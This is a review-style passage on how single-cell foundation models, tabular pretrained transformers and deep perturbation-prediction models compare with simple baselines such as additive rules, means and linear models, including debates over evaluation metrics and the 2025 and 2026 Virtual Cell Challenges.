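Single-cell foundation models are the most ambitious attempt to make up for the shortage of labelled samples. Two of the best known, scGPT and Geneformer, are transformers trained to predict hidden genes in each cell's data.

scGPT receives the identity of each gene and its expression level, grouped into bins, and predicts the hidden levels. Geneformer receives a list of genes ranked by their expression, adjusted for how abundant each gene is across all the training cells, and predicts which genes are missing. According to *Single-Cell Whole-Transcriptome Detection Expands the Observable RNA Space for AI Virtual-Cell Models*, this ranking loses information about absolute amounts and about genes with no expression.

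A network has to learn which genes tend to be active together in order to fill the gaps well, and that knowledge might be useful for diseases with few patients. In *Current opinions on large cellular models*, one of Geneformer's developers describes using limited patient data to find potential drug targets for cardiomyopathy, a disease of the heart muscle. The team then confirmed the targets in experiments on cells.

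A pretrained model turns each cell into an embedding, a list of several hundred numbers that summarises it. Researchers can use the embeddings without further training (zero-shot use) or fine-tune the model on labelled cells first.

Kedzierska, Crawford and colleagues (2025), in *Zero-shot evaluation reveals limitations of single-cell foundation models*, tested scGPT and Geneformer zero-shot, on grouping cells by type and on removing batch effects. They used three simpler approaches as baselines:

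- Selecting the genes whose expression varies most between cells.
- Harmony, which adjusts the PCA coordinates of cells so that different batches overlap.
- scVI, a much smaller autoencoder, which researchers train on the dataset they want to analyse.

Neither foundation model consistently outperformed these baselines. On the gap-filling task it was pretrained to do, scGPT was no better than predicting average values, while Geneformer did relatively well on blood cells but worse on other datasets. Pretraining scGPT on more cells did not always help. Grouping by cell type was poor even on datasets used in pretraining.

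Fine-tuning makes these models more competitive, but results for labelling cell types conflict. *Representation learning of single-cell RNA-seq data* (Ahlmann-Eltze, Barkmann and colleagues, 2026) reviews several comparisons. Boiarsky and colleagues found that penalised logistic regression did as well as fine-tuned scGPT and a similar model, scBERT, even with small training sets. Another team found fine-tuned scGPT more accurate than a support vector machine.

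A support vector machine came first, followed by fine-tuned scBERT, even in one comparison in the review that took its labels from cells researchers had physically sorted by type. The source of the labels matters because researchers often assign cell types by clustering the same expression data with standard methods, and tests based on the resulting labels may favour simple methods.

Pretraining looks most useful when labels are very scarce or the data are unfamiliar. *A unified framework enables accessible deployment and comprehensive benchmarking* (2026) found that selecting 2,000 variable genes and running PCA was often better than zero-shot embeddings. With only one labelled cell of each type, however, many foundation models outperformed raw gene expression. Ahlmann-Eltze and colleagues describe another study, in which pretraining on more than 20 million cells before fine-tuning gave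 no advantage over training from scratch when the test cells resembled the training cells. Pretraining did help on smaller datasets and on cells unlike those in training.

Other results favour the foundation models. In one batch-correction benchmark from the review, scGPT was among the best methods after fine-tuning with batch information, although it did very poorly zero-shot. *Evaluating the Utilities of Foundation Models in Single-Cell Data Analysis* (2026) tested 11 models on 8 tasks and 29 datasets, and ranked scGPT, Geneformer and CellFM highest. That ranking combines performance with ease of use, so it doesn't show that these models beat simpler methods.

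Labelling cells is also much easier than predicting a patient's outcome. Cell types often differ in the expression of many genes, and one dataset may contain thousands of labelled cells, whereas each patient supplies only one outcome. Better descriptions of the cells could still reduce the number of patients needed, but accuracy fell when Smith and colleagues pretrained autoencoders on tissue samples and then predicted patients' outcomes. Those autoencoders were much simpler than current foundation models, so newer models might do better.

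### Pretraining on synthetic tables

A different kind of pretraining has been more successful, and it uses no biological data at all. TabPFN is a transformer for making predictions from small tables, in which each row is a sample and each column a feature. It works as follows:

1. The developers generate a synthetic table from a random network of causes and effects, and choose one column as the label.
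2. They hide the label in some of the rows. The transformer predicts the hidden labels from the rest of the table, and they adjust its weights to reduce the error.
3. They repeat this with millions of different tables.
4. To use the finished model, a researcher enters a table of patients with known labels along with the new patients. The model predicts the missing labels directly, without any change to its weights.

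TabPFN's transformer learns a general procedure for making predictions from small tables. Ridge regression assumes that many features have small effects, whereas TabPFN's assumptions come from the synthetic tables it was trained on, so it should work well only on data that resemble those tables.

Early versions of TabPFN were unsuitable for most genomic data. TabPFNv2 was designed for at most 500 features, and the computation needed to relate every feature to every other grows with the square of their number. In *TabPFN-Wide*, Kolberg, Kreuer and colleagues (2025) used TabPFNv2 to classify the subtypes of five cancers from the expression of about 14,000 to 19,000 genes. Its average AUC was 0.81, compared with 0.96 for both a random forest and XGBoost, which builds decision trees one after another so that each corrects the errors of the earlier ones.

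TabPFN-Wide is a version of TabPFNv2 trained further on synthetic tables with up to 5,000 features, made by adding noisy mixtures of the original columns. It had an average AUC of 0.97. Its lead over the tree-based methods was small, given standard errors of up to 0.04 for individual cancers, and the comparison left out penalised regression.

López-García and colleagues included penalised regression in a larger test, published in November 2026. Their model, TabOmics, is about the same size as TabPFNv2 but can process tens of thousands of features at once. The newest TabPFN in the test, version 3.5, is about 30 times larger and accepts up to 20,000 features, but uses at most 768 in each pass. The table gives average AUCs for 46 classification tasks, mostly on cancer. The pretrained models average eight passes for each prediction.

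| Method | Mixed wide tables | MLOmics (cancer) | Shamir (cancer) | All 46 tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TabOmics | 0.946 | 0.938 | 0.947 | 0.943 |
| TabPFN-3.5 | 0.948 | 0.938 | 0.945 | 0.942 |
| TabPFN-Wide | 0.942 | 0.930 | 0.943 | 0.936 |
| XGBoost | 0.917 | 0.909 | 0.925 | 0.915 |
| Random forest | 0.927 | 0.905 | 0.920 | 0.914 |
| Elastic net | 0.936 | 0.894 | 0.916 | 0.910 |

TabOmics did better than the elastic net on 41 of the 46 tasks, and better than each tree-based method on 45. This is a real change from earlier benchmarks, but more tuning of the classical methods might have narrowed the gap, since López-García and colleagues ran the random forest and XGBoost without tuning and tried only five penalty strengths for the elastic net. On the eight tasks that used gene expression alone, the best models reached an average AUC of 0.973, while a logistic regression using 500 genes,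 chosen by a standard statistical test on the training data, reached 0.961.

Several of the tasks are also partly circular. For example, the breast cancer subtypes are defined by the expression of 50 genes, and those genes are among the features in the expression tasks. Copy number provides a fairer test because it wasn't used to define the labels. The average AUC with copy number was 0.877 for a single pass of TabOmics and 0.731 for the elastic net. Many of the 46 tasks use different measurements from the same patients, so they are not independent, but a gap this large is hard to attribute to weak tuning alone.

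Very wide tables with few informative features remain difficult. Kolberg and colleagues report that TabPFN-Wide can handle more than 30,000 features. In simulated genotype data, TabPFN-Wide and XGBoost lost the least accuracy as the number of irrelevant variants grew. But when López-García and colleagues simulated tables with 50 training samples and 30,000 features, at most seven of them informative, TabPFN-Wide's AUC was 0.484, no better than guessing, while TabOmics reached about 0.64.

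The TabOmics and TabPFN-Wide teams did not test their models on survival or response to treatment. The released versions can only sort samples into classes, so they cannot directly use data from patients who are still alive when a study ends.

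## Why did sums and averages beat deep models at predicting gene perturbations?

Developers of single-cell foundation models hoped that pretraining on millions of cells would also let their models predict the results of experiments nobody has run. The task is to predict the expression of thousands of genes after a researcher raises or lowers the activity of one or two. *Deep-learning-based gene perturbation effect prediction does not yet outperform simple linear baselines* (Ahlmann-Eltze, Huber and Anders, 2025) compared seven deep models with rules simple enough to work out by hand and found that none of the deep models consistently did better.

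The task has two main versions. In one, researchers have measured the effects of perturbing gene A and gene B separately and want to predict the effect of perturbing both. In the other, they want to predict the effect of perturbing a gene that was never perturbed in the training data.

### How GEARS and scGPT make predictions

GEARS is a neural network that builds in existing knowledge about genes. Roohani, Huang and Leskovec (2023), in *Predicting transcriptional outcomes of novel multigene perturbations with GEARS*, describe two graphs that it uses. One links genes whose expression rises and falls together in the training data. The other links genes that share many entries in Gene Ontology, a public catalogue of what genes do. A prediction takes four steps:

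1. Each gene has two embeddings, one for how it responds to perturbations and one for what perturbing it does. GEARS mixes each embedding with those of the gene's neighbours in one of the graphs.
2. If two genes are perturbed, GEARS adds their perturbation embeddings and passes the sum through further layers.
3. It combines the result with each gene's response embedding to predict how much that gene's expression changes, then adjusts this for the predicted changes in all the other genes.
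4. It adds the predicted changes to the expression of an unperturbed cell.

The Gene Ontology graph lets GEARS make predictions for a gene that nobody has perturbed, because the gene's embedding draws on those of genes with similar functions.

scGPT relies on its pretraining instead. Cui, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *scGPT*, fine-tuned it on perturbation experiments. The model receives an unperturbed cell, with an extra label on the genes to be perturbed, and learns to output the expression of a perturbed one.

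Both teams reported improvements. On the 20 genes that changed most, GEARS's squared error was 30 to 50 percent lower than its baselines' for single-gene perturbations and more than 30 percent lower for pairs. For four of five types of interaction, it was also over 40 percent more precise at identifying the gene pairs that interacted that way. On two datasets, scGPT's predictions then correlated more strongly with measured expression than those of GEARS and CPA, an earlier autoencoder.

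The baselines were weak, though. Roohani and colleagues compared GEARS with CPA, with predicting no change, and with a linear model that spreads a perturbation's effect through an inferred gene regulatory network. They mention that a "naive model" could add the effects of two genes, and they plot this sum for one pair, but they don't describe it as a baseline.

### Adding the effects of two genes

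For each measured gene, the additive rule is:

prediction = A + B − control

Suppose a gene's expression, on a logarithmic scale, is 2.0 in control cells, 3.0 after perturbing gene A and 2.5 after perturbing gene B. The additive rule predicts 3.0 + 2.5 − 2.0 = 3.5 after perturbing both. It subtracts the control level because the sum counts it twice. The rule has no weights to fit and uses no data on double perturbations.

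Ahlmann-Eltze and colleagues tested the deep models on data from an experiment in K562, a line of leukaemia cells. The experimenters had used CRISPR activation, which raises a gene's expression, on 100 single genes and 124 pairs. Ahlmann-Eltze's team trained the models on all 100 single genes and 62 of the pairs, held out the other 62 pairs, and repeated this with five random splits.

Four of the models (GEARS, scGPT, CPA and the foundation model scFoundation) can predict perturbations directly. The other three (Geneformer, scBERT and UCE) are foundation models not designed for this task, so the team added a ridge regression to turn their embeddings into expression levels. The error for each pair was the distance √Σ(ŷ − y)² between predicted and observed expression, with the sum taken over the 1,000 most highly expressed genes.

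All seven deep models had substantially larger errors than the additive rule. The result was the same when the team used other sets of genes or measured the correlation between predicted and observed changes.

The additive rule can't predict interactions between genes, which are a major reason to want a more complex model. Ahlmann-Eltze and colleagues counted an interaction wherever observed expression differed from the additive prediction by more than noise would explain. They found 5,035 among 124,000 combinations of a perturbed pair and a measured gene, or about 4 percent, so for most genes the sum is close to the observed expression. *What Makes a Representation Good for Single-Cell Perturbation Prediction?* (2026) also found the additive rule competitive on these data, and gives weak interactions as the likely reason.

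In the example above, an observed level of 3.2 would indicate a buffering interaction, because the joint effect is smaller than the sum of the separate effects. A level of 4.0 would indicate synergy. Buffering accounted for 2.3 percent of all measured values and synergy for 0.6 percent. In the remaining interactions, A and B pushed the gene's expression in opposite directions.

To test whether a model could find interactions, the team took the predictions that differed most from the additive rule and checked how many were real interactions. A rule that always predicts no change can compete in this test. In the example, it predicts 2.0, which is 1.5 below the sum, so it counts as predicting a strong interaction. The rule will be right fairly often if buffering is common among genes that both perturbations change strongly.

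None of the deep models found interactions better than this rule did. They mostly predicted buffering too, and their rare predictions of synergy were usually wrong.

### Predicting the effect of a gene that nobody has perturbed

The additive rule needs data on each gene separately, so it is no use for a gene with no perturbation data. The simplest alternative is the mean, which predicts the average expression across all the training perturbations, whatever the new gene is. Ahlmann-Eltze and colleagues also used a linear model:

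Y ≈ GWPᵀ + b

- Y is the training data, with a row for each measured gene and a column for each perturbation. Each entry is an average over many cells.
- b is each measured gene's average across the training perturbations, so b alone is the mean baseline.
- G describes each measured gene with K numbers.
- P describes each perturbation with L numbers. (Pᵀ is the same table with rows and columns swapped.)
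- W is a K × L table of weights that links the two descriptions.

The team obtained G by running PCA on the training data and keeping 10 components. For P, they reused the rows of G for the perturbed genes. This works if genes that respond to perturbations in similar ways also have similar effects when perturbed. W then has only 100 weights, which ridge regression can calculate in one step. To predict the effect of a new perturbation, the model looks up the target gene's row in G.

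They tested these baselines on three datasets that used CRISPR interference to silence genes, two from K562 and one from RPE1, a line of retinal cells. They held out between 24 and 210 perturbations in each. None of GEARS, scGPT or the repurposed foundation models consistently beat the mean or the linear model. They left out CPA because it can't predict unseen perturbations, and scFoundation because two of the source datasets lacked most of the genes it requires.

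G and P in the linear model can come from any source, so the team put the gene embeddings from scGPT and scFoundation into G, and the Gene Ontology information from GEARS into P. The linear model then did as well as scGPT and GEARS or better. With the scGPT or scFoundation embeddings, it also beat the mean, but it didn't consistently beat the version that used only the training data. So pretraining on cell atlases captured something relevant but added little to what a small perturbation dataset already contained.

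Only one approach consistently beat all the others. It took P, the numbers describing each perturbation, from a different perturbation experiment. To predict effects in RPE1 cells, the team summarised each perturbation's effects in K562 cells as ten numbers. For the larger K562 dataset, they used data from RPE1 cells, and for the smaller one, they used another experiment on K562 cells. The predictions were more accurate for genes expressed at similar levels in the two cell lines.

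This result suggests that the kind of pretraining data matters more than the amount. A cell atlas shows which genes are active together, but not what happens when one of them changes. The activity of two genes might rise and fall together because a third controls both, in which case silencing one would not affect the other. A perturbation experiment can distinguish this case from one in which one of the two genes controls the other.

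However, the winning model had an easier task because it had data from other cells in which the same gene had already been silenced. The deep models didn't receive these data, so the comparison doesn't show that a linear model would use them better than a deep one. The method also can't help with a gene that nobody has perturbed in any cell.

Later work confirms that effects often carry over between cell lines. *Learning Adaptive Perturbation-Conditioned Contexts for Robust Transcriptional Response Prediction* (2026) compared eleven methods in a cross-cell-line test. Averaging the effects of the same perturbation in the training lines gave the best correlation with the observed changes. This correlation was at least 0.7 for 59 percent of the perturbations.

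### Why did the deep models do no better than an average?

The deep models' predictions varied too little. For most genes, scGPT, UCE and scBERT predicted nearly the same expression across perturbations, and the predictions of GEARS and scFoundation varied much less than the real data. Ahlmann-Eltze and colleagues noticed this when the same two haemoglobin genes kept appearing among the top predicted interactions. Single perturbations changed the expression of these genes strongly, but most of the models predicted almost no change when two genes were perturbed together. A model whose predictions hardly vary can't do much better than the mean, because the mean is the constant prediction with the smallest squared error on the training data.

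One likely cause is the small number of independent examples. *Benchmarking foundation cell models for post-perturbation RNA-seq prediction* (Csendes, Sanz and colleagues, 2025) tested scGPT and scFoundation on four datasets with about 69,000 to 163,000 cells each, but only 87 to 1,544 different perturbations. The table gives the correlation between predicted and observed changes in gene expression from control. The random forest received Gene Ontology information about each perturbed gene.

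| Dataset | Perturbations | Mean | scGPT | scFoundation | Random forest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adamson (K562) | 87 | 0.711 | 0.641 | 0.552 | 0.739 |
| Norman (K562, includes pairs) | 284 | 0.557 | 0.554 | 0.459 | 0.586 |
| Replogle (K562) | 1,093 | 0.373 | 0.327 | 0.269 | 0.480 |
| Replogle (RPE1) | 1,544 | 0.628 | 0.596 | 0.471 | 0.648 |

The random forest did best on all four datasets, so a model can beat the mean without perturbation data from other cells. It also did better than the fine-tuned scGPT when Csendes and colleagues replaced its Gene Ontology features with scGPT's own gene embeddings. This agrees with the linear model's results. The embeddings contain some useful information, but fine-tuning on so few perturbations doesn't make good use of it.

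The mean scores well partly because many perturbations have similar effects. In the Adamson dataset, which targeted genes involved in a single stress response, the median correlation between the effects of two perturbations was 0.662. In the Replogle K562 dataset, which covers a much wider range of genes, it was 0.117, and the random forest beat the mean by a larger margin. Huber and Ahlmann-Eltze (2025) acknowledge in *Benchmarking perturbation predictions* that the mean's success also depends partly on how researchers score predictions.

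Wong, Hill and Moccia (2025), in *Simple controls exceed best deep learning algorithms and reveal foundation model effectiveness*, tested whether pretraining helped scGPT. Replacing all of its pretrained weights with random ones before fine-tuning changed its average correlation by only 0.004. Removing the transformer from this randomly initialized version changed the correlation by about 0.02 and made training roughly 20 times faster. So on these datasets, neither pretraining on 33 million cells nor the transformer made much difference to the predictions.

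The original papers compared their deep models with weak baselines, which hid the fact that sums and averages could do better. CPA was never designed to predict unseen perturbations, so beating it on them is little evidence that a model predicts them well. According to Ahlmann-Eltze and colleagues, the linear model in scGPT's benchmark appears to have predicted no change for any unseen perturbation.

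Scoring only the 20 genes that changed most also favoured scGPT, because those 20 often include the perturbed gene, and predicting that a silenced gene will have low expression is trivial. In Wong and colleagues' tests, scGPT was slightly ahead of the mean on this score, by 0.04 on average. When they adjusted the mean to predict zero expression for a silenced target and twice the average for an activated one, it was ahead of scGPT by 0.03. Csendes and colleagues also found that scGPT's score fell when they removed the target gene from the list.

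### How reliable are these comparisons?

Ahlmann-Eltze and colleagues name several limitations of their study. They used only four datasets, chosen because the GEARS, scGPT and scFoundation papers had used them. They describe all four as coming from cancer cell lines, which some foundation models exclude from pretraining because they carry so many mutations. However, one of the lines, RPE1, derives from normal retinal cells. They also didn't remove perturbations that failed to change their target gene.

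Ahlmann-Eltze and colleagues mostly ran the deep models with default settings and limited fine-tuning to three days, which gave scFoundation only five passes through the data. This may have held scFoundation back, although when Csendes and colleagues trained it for ten passes, by which point it had stopped improving, it still scored below the mean baseline. Ahlmann-Eltze and colleagues also asked the models' developers to check their code. CPA's developers sent a correction, but it made CPA's results worse, so Ahlmann-Eltze and colleagues reported the original ones.

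Wong and colleagues found that the version of the Adamson dataset distributed with GEARS, which many studies use, mislabelled some perturbed cells as controls. Correcting the labels made little difference to their results.

The mean predicts the same outcome whichever gene is perturbed, so it can't help a drug discovery researcher decide which gene to perturb next. But it is a useful baseline. Wong and colleagues argue that if a model can't beat the mean, there is no evidence that it has learned how one gene affects another.

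### The same stimulus in a new cell type

A related task is to predict how one cell type will respond to a drug or infection, using responses measured only in other types. A common deep model for this is scGen, an autoencoder. In *A Neural-Network-Free Calibration Matches or Beats Deep Single-Cell Perturbation Response Models*, Sun, Zheng and colleagues (2026) compared scGen with a simple baseline that adds the average change seen in the other cell types to the new type's control expression.

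On immune cells treated with interferon, a protein that triggers antiviral defences, this baseline had an R² of 0.810 for the 100 genes that changed most, compared with 0.868 for scGen. The baseline's main fault was that it predicted too small a response in some cell types and too large a response in others. Sun and colleagues corrected this by multiplying the average change by a single number for each cell type:

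prediction = control + s × average change

They estimated s from how active the interferon-response genes were in the untreated cells, using a straight line fitted to the other cell types. This alone raised R² to 0.872, so one number per cell type accounted for scGen's whole advantage on this measure. R² rose to 0.924 when they also gave more weight to cell types whose untreated expression was similar.

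The full method also rescales real control cells to match the predicted average and variance of each gene. Across four datasets, which also covered gut infections and the immune responses of four species, it was significantly better than scGen on eight of nine measures. scPRAM, the strongest of three newer deep models, did well on two datasets but poorly on the two gut infections. Sun and colleagues ran these newer models with default settings, so tuning might have improved them. They also left out experiments that perturb genes. They expect their method to fail when a stimulus turns cells into a different type, because it can only scale a response seen in other cells up or down.

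## Does deep learning still lose when perturbation predictions are scored differently?

The mean baseline may owe part of its success to how predictions are scored. Mejia, Miller and colleagues (2025), in *Diversity by Design*, tested this by comparing it with a "technical duplicate", which approximates a repeat of the same experiment. They randomly split the cells with each perturbation into two halves and used the average of one half to predict the average of the other. On a large dataset of silenced genes, the duplicate had a larger squared error than the mean baseline, even though the baseline makes the same prediction whichever gene is silenced.

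### How can an average beat a repeat of the experiment?

Most perturbations change only a few genes, while squared error counts all genes equally. Suppose a dataset measures 8,000 genes, and one perturbation changes 25 of them by one unit each. If the random variation between cells has a variance of 0.25 for every gene, an average over 32 cells has an error variance of 0.25/32, or 0.0078. Scored against the same 32 cells, the two predictions do as follows:

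- The mean of all perturbations has almost no noise of its own but misses the 25 changes. Its squared error per gene is 0.0078 + 25/8,000 = 0.0109.
- The duplicate gets the 25 changes right but adds its own noise to all 8,000 genes. Its squared error is 0.0078 + 0.0078 = 0.0156.

But on the 25 genes that changed, the mean's error is 1.008 and the duplicate's is still 0.0156. Mejia and colleagues call this signal dilution. It follows from the trade-off between bias and variance. *Bias-variance analysis*, a supplement to a 2025 paper in *Genome Biology*, shows that a model with no perturbation effect can have a lower squared error than the true model.

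Many researchers instead use the correlation between predicted and observed changes from control cells. This score has a different weakness, because it can be high even when a prediction ignores which gene was perturbed. Perturbed cells often differ from control cells in ways that hardly depend on the perturbed gene, for example because losing any of several genes triggers the same stress response. The observed change is then a shared shift plus a specific effect, and the mean predicts the shared shift almost perfectly. If the shared shift has three times the variance of the specific effect across genes, and the two are uncorrelated, the mean's correlation with the observed change is about √(3/4), or 0.87.

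Mejia and colleagues tested this on real data by moving the control reference in steps from the average of the perturbed cells to the real control average, and then the same distance beyond it. The mean baseline scored better as the reference moved further from the perturbed cells.

### Giving more weight to the genes that respond

Mejia and colleagues propose a weighted squared error, Σwᵢ(yᵢ − ŷᵢ)², with weights calculated separately for each perturbation:

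1. For each gene, calculate a t-score for the difference between cells with this perturbation and all other perturbed cells.
2. Ignore the signs, rescale the scores to run from 0 to 1, and square them. A gene that scores 0.1 after rescaling gets a hundredth of the top gene's weight.
3. Divide by the total, so that the weights add up to 1.

They also define a weighted R², which measures changes from the average of all perturbed cells instead of from control cells. The mean baseline predicts zero change for every gene on this scale, so its weighted R² cannot exceed zero. Any positive score therefore means a model has learned something about the specific perturbation.

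A metric is well calibrated if it gives clearly different scores to predictions known to be good and predictions known to be bad. Mejia and colleagues used the technical duplicate as the positive control, and the control average and the mean of all perturbations as negative controls. With the weights, the duplicate scored best, as it should, and the control average scored worst.

GEARS still did poorly when only the metric changed. On pairs of activated genes, a version trained on ordinary squared error had a median weighted R² of −0.068, no better than the mean. When Mejia and colleagues retrained GEARS on the weighted error, the median rose to 0.555, close to the duplicate. They found the same trend with an unweighted correlation restricted to the genes that respond, which matters because a model trained on the weighted error will naturally do better on weighted metrics. The retrained model's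 predictions also varied much more between perturbations, so the original training objective had partly caused the nearly constant predictions that earlier benchmarks found.

These results are weaker evidence for deep learning because the comparison on pairs left out the additive rule, which had beaten GEARS in the original benchmark. Weighted training helped less on genes with no perturbation data. GEARS overtook the mean only on the 5 percent of perturbations that changed the most genes.

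In a larger follow-up, *Deep Learning-Based Genetic Perturbation Models Do Outperform Uninformative Baselines on Well-Calibrated Metrics*, Miller and colleagues (2025) examined 13 metrics on 14 datasets, using a new version of the duplicate as the positive control. They found that squared error and the correlation of changes from control were often poorly calibrated, while weighted and rank-based metrics were consistently better. On the well-calibrated metrics, deep models outperformed the mean, the control average and linear baselines, and in some cases also the additive rule for pairs.

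The choice of metric can also affect how models rank when they predict responses to drugs instead of gene perturbations. *The Metric Picks the Winner* (2026) found that changing the metric reversed the ranking of models on chemically unfamiliar drugs, though it tested this on only one dataset.

Weighting also has a drawback. Genes that don't respond get almost no weight, so a model's score drops little when it wrongly predicts that hundreds of them will change. Those false positives are expensive for a biologist following up the predicted genes in the laboratory.

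### Removing the shift that all perturbations share

Viñas Torné, Wiatrak and colleagues (2025) also corrected for the shared shift in *Systema*, but reached a less favourable conclusion about deep models. They tested CPA, GEARS and scGPT on ten datasets covering five cell lines. When scored by the usual correlation of changes from control, the mean beat all three models on single-gene perturbations in every dataset. For two-gene perturbations, the baseline averaged the profiles of the two single perturbations, substituting the overall mean for any gene not perturbed in training. Its correlation was 11 percent higher than that of GEARS, the best deep model on that test.

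The study measured the shared shift as the cosine similarity between each perturbation's change from control and the average change. A value of 1 means that the two point in the same direction, and 0 means that they are unrelated. The similarity averaged 0.76 in the Adamson dataset, 0.50 in Norman and 0.32 in Replogle K562. Across the ten datasets, this average correlated strongly with the deep models' scores (0.91 for scGPT and 0.95 for GEARS), so a high published score may mostly reflect the choice of dataset.

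The shift comes partly from choosing genes with related functions, as in the Adamson and Norman experiments, and partly from a general reaction to damage. In the RPE1 dataset, 46 percent of perturbed cells were in the resting and growth phase before DNA copying, compared with 25 percent of control cells. Many of the perturbations damage chromosomes, and RPE1 cells respond by pausing their division. The difference was much smaller in K562 cells, which lack a working version of p53, a protein that helps trigger this pause.

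The shared shift can therefore be a real biological effect. Predicting it helps researchers estimate how a perturbed cell will differ from an untreated one, but it doesn't help them choose which gene to perturb.

When Viñas Torné and colleagues measured changes from the average perturbation instead, all the methods had low correlations on unseen single-gene perturbations, with scGPT slightly ahead. For gene pairs, GEARS and scGPT were the only methods that avoided negative correlations when neither gene appeared in training. If at least one gene had appeared, averaging the two single-gene perturbations did about as well as GEARS and scGPT.

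They also checked whether each prediction was closer to the measured result for the right perturbation than to the results for others. The models were barely better than the mean by this measure. Their errors were systematic, though. scGPT did particularly well on genes involved in making proteins, and its predictions could partly separate perturbations that destabilise chromosomes from those that don't, with an AUC of 0.73. None of the other methods did much better than chance at this.

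### Easy and hard perturbations

If most perturbations in a test set have similar effects, a model's success on the unusual ones will hardly change its average score. *Where Simple Baselines Fail*, presented at a machine learning conference in 2026, measures this with "baseline saturation", the share of the range between the negative and positive controls that a simple baseline already covers for each perturbation. Suppose the negative control scores 0.1, the positive control (a repeat of the experiment) scores 0.7, and the baseline scores 0.6. The baseline covers 0.5 of the 0.6 between the controls, so saturation is 83 percent and a better model can gain little.

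Across nine CRISPR datasets and six kinds of test, simple baselines nearly solved about 40 percent of cases, while about 30 percent were resistant. On the resistant cases, scGPT, GEARS and a third deep model, PRESAGE, beat the baselines. They predicted which genes would respond and in which direction, but not the size of the response. Cases were resistant mainly because their effects differed from the dataset's average, and the same gene could be resistant in one cell type but not in another.

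This is good evidence that the deep models learn something the baselines miss, but the size of their lead is hard to interpret. If two methods are equally accurate overall and make different errors, the second will look better on cases chosen because the first failed. A useful check would be to test the baselines on cases where the deep models fail.

Curated test sets can also make a simple rule look good. *Rethinking Perturbation Prediction Baselines* (Sun, Zhu and Chen, 2026) examines yes-or-no versions of the task, such as whether a gene's expression changes and whether it rises or falls. Its majority-vote baseline, which gives each measured gene the same answer for every perturbation, was right 62 to 80 percent of the time on curated benchmarks but was far less accurate on the full, unfiltered data. A language model that is right 75 percent of the time on such a benchmark may therefore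 have learned only which genes usually respond. On the unfiltered data, a nearest-neighbour classifier, which copies the results of perturbing similar genes, matched methods based on large language models.

### Which disagreements are about metrics?

The dispute over whether deep learning beats the mean baseline is largely about metrics. The same predictions can do worse than the mean on squared error and better on a weighted score, and both results can be correct. The newer metrics are designed to give the mean a poor score, so a model can beat it on them without predicting well.

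*A Pitfall in the Evaluation of Gene Perturbation Models* (Panagopoulos, Omidi and colleagues, 2026) compared deep models with simpler methods that use information about the perturbed gene. Among eight methods tested on six datasets of single silenced genes, a random forest using Gene Ontology information did best overall, followed by a random forest using scFoundation's pretrained embeddings. Both did better than two neural networks, GEARS and the Large Perturbation Model, and better than the linear model from the original benchmark. The study used default settings for every method, so tuning could change the order, and it did not test scGPT.

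This result can be consistent with that of Miller and colleagues, because a deep model can beat a linear one and still lose to a random forest. Their main comparison was with the mean, the control average, and linear and additive baselines. As in earlier tests, pretrained embeddings were useful when combined with a simple method.

Panagopoulos and colleagues also found an error in a common way of checking which genes a model predicts will change. Many models predict a single average profile for each perturbation, but the standard software compares groups of cells. Researchers therefore copy the profile many times, and a statistical test treats the copies as independent cells. With 100 copies and 100 control cells, this multiplies the test statistic by about 7.62. A negligible shift of 0.3 standard errors would then appear to be about 2.3, above the usual significance threshold of 1.96.

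In experiments by Panagopoulos and colleagues, 67.1 percent of 620.9 million perturbation-gene pairs passed the test. This made precision, the share of predicted genes that really changed, unreliable. When they raised the number of genes considered from 50 to the maximum (up to 4,000), a different method came first in 86.7 percent of comparisons. Squared error and correlation gave much more stable rankings. The team therefore based its final comparison on short lists of genes, where the copying matters less.

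### The 2025 Virtual Cell Challenge

In a public contest, the organisers choose the metrics in advance, but entrants can then optimise for them, as happened in 2025. Arc Institute's *Virtual Cell Challenge 2025 Wrap-Up* reports that more than 300 teams made final submissions, which the organisers scored in three ways:

- Mean absolute error, averaged over all genes.
- A differential expression score, for identifying the genes that rise or fall.
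- A perturbation discrimination score, for whether each prediction is closer to the measured effect of its own perturbation than to those of others.

Almost all the models did worse than the mean baseline on absolute error. The rules did not penalise teams for this, so the leading teams largely ignored the metric and concentrated on the other two.

Teams could raise the discrimination score just by scaling up their predictions. For example, perturbation A might change two genes by +2 and +2, and perturbation B might change them by +0.2 and −0.2. If a model predicts +0.5 and +0.5 for A, the directions are right, but the sum of the absolute differences is 3 from A and only 1 from B, so the prediction is closer to B. Multiplying it by ten gives +5 and +5, which is 6 from A and 10 from B. The prediction is now closer to A, although its absolute error has doubled. With large enough predictions,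 the score depends almost entirely on their signs.

BioMap Research won with a pretrained single-cell model that also used protein embeddings. After finding that purely AI-based approaches did not consistently beat statistical baselines, the team added two simple statistics from the training data, each gene's average expression and how often it responded to a perturbation. The team also repeated its predicted averages to meet the requirements of the differential expression score. Panagopoulos and colleagues later warned about this kind of copying.

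The second-placed method was a fully connected network that used protein embeddings and was designed with the contest's metrics in mind. The third-placed method was a statistical framework that combined measured effects from other cell lines, then scaled them to improve the discrimination score.

Because absolute error had stopped affecting the leaderboard, Arc Institute added a separate prize for the best average rank on seven metrics. Altos Labs won it with a deep generative model pretrained on about 7 million cells, including some from the company's own perturbation experiments. This is the best result for deep learning in the contest, though a good average rank among the entrants doesn't show that the model beat the mean baseline on each metric. Arc Institute concluded that models did not yet consistently outperform naive baselines across all metrics.

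### The 2026 Virtual Cell Challenge

In 2026, unlike in 2025, Arc Institute provided no perturbation data, only unperturbed cells from each new line and a list of genes to silence. It used three cell lines for a public leaderboard and three others for the final test. It also replaced the three metrics with a combination of six to make optimising for any single metric harder.

Teams could use any data from other cells. DeepTech深科技's *Arc虚拟细胞大赛出结果了，前七名都用真实实验找答案* (2026), a Chinese report on the results, notes that public K562 data already covered 277 of the 300 test genes, and that data from two other cell lines covered 298. So the main difficulty was working out how a known effect would differ in a new cell line.

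Illumina, which makes DNA sequencing machines, won with a score of 0.4399. The next six teams were close together:

| Place | Team | Score | Main source of predictions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Illumina | 0.4399 | Its own atlas of perturbations in over 200 cell lines, combined by statistical meta-analysis |
| 2 | FlowState | 0.3348 | 222 public datasets from 86 cellular contexts |
| 3 | Xaira Therapeutics | 0.3263 | A foundation model's predictions, combined with measured effects and statistically corrected |

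The top five teams all started from measured effects of silencing the same genes in other cells, and adapted them to the new cell line. The same kind of information gave a linear model its advantage in the original benchmark. FlowState, a team of two independent researchers, used no existing pretrained model, while Xaira's foundation model had been trained on more than 37 million cells. Illumina's large lead may be due as much to its private data as to its methods, so the result is not a clean comparison of deep and classical models.

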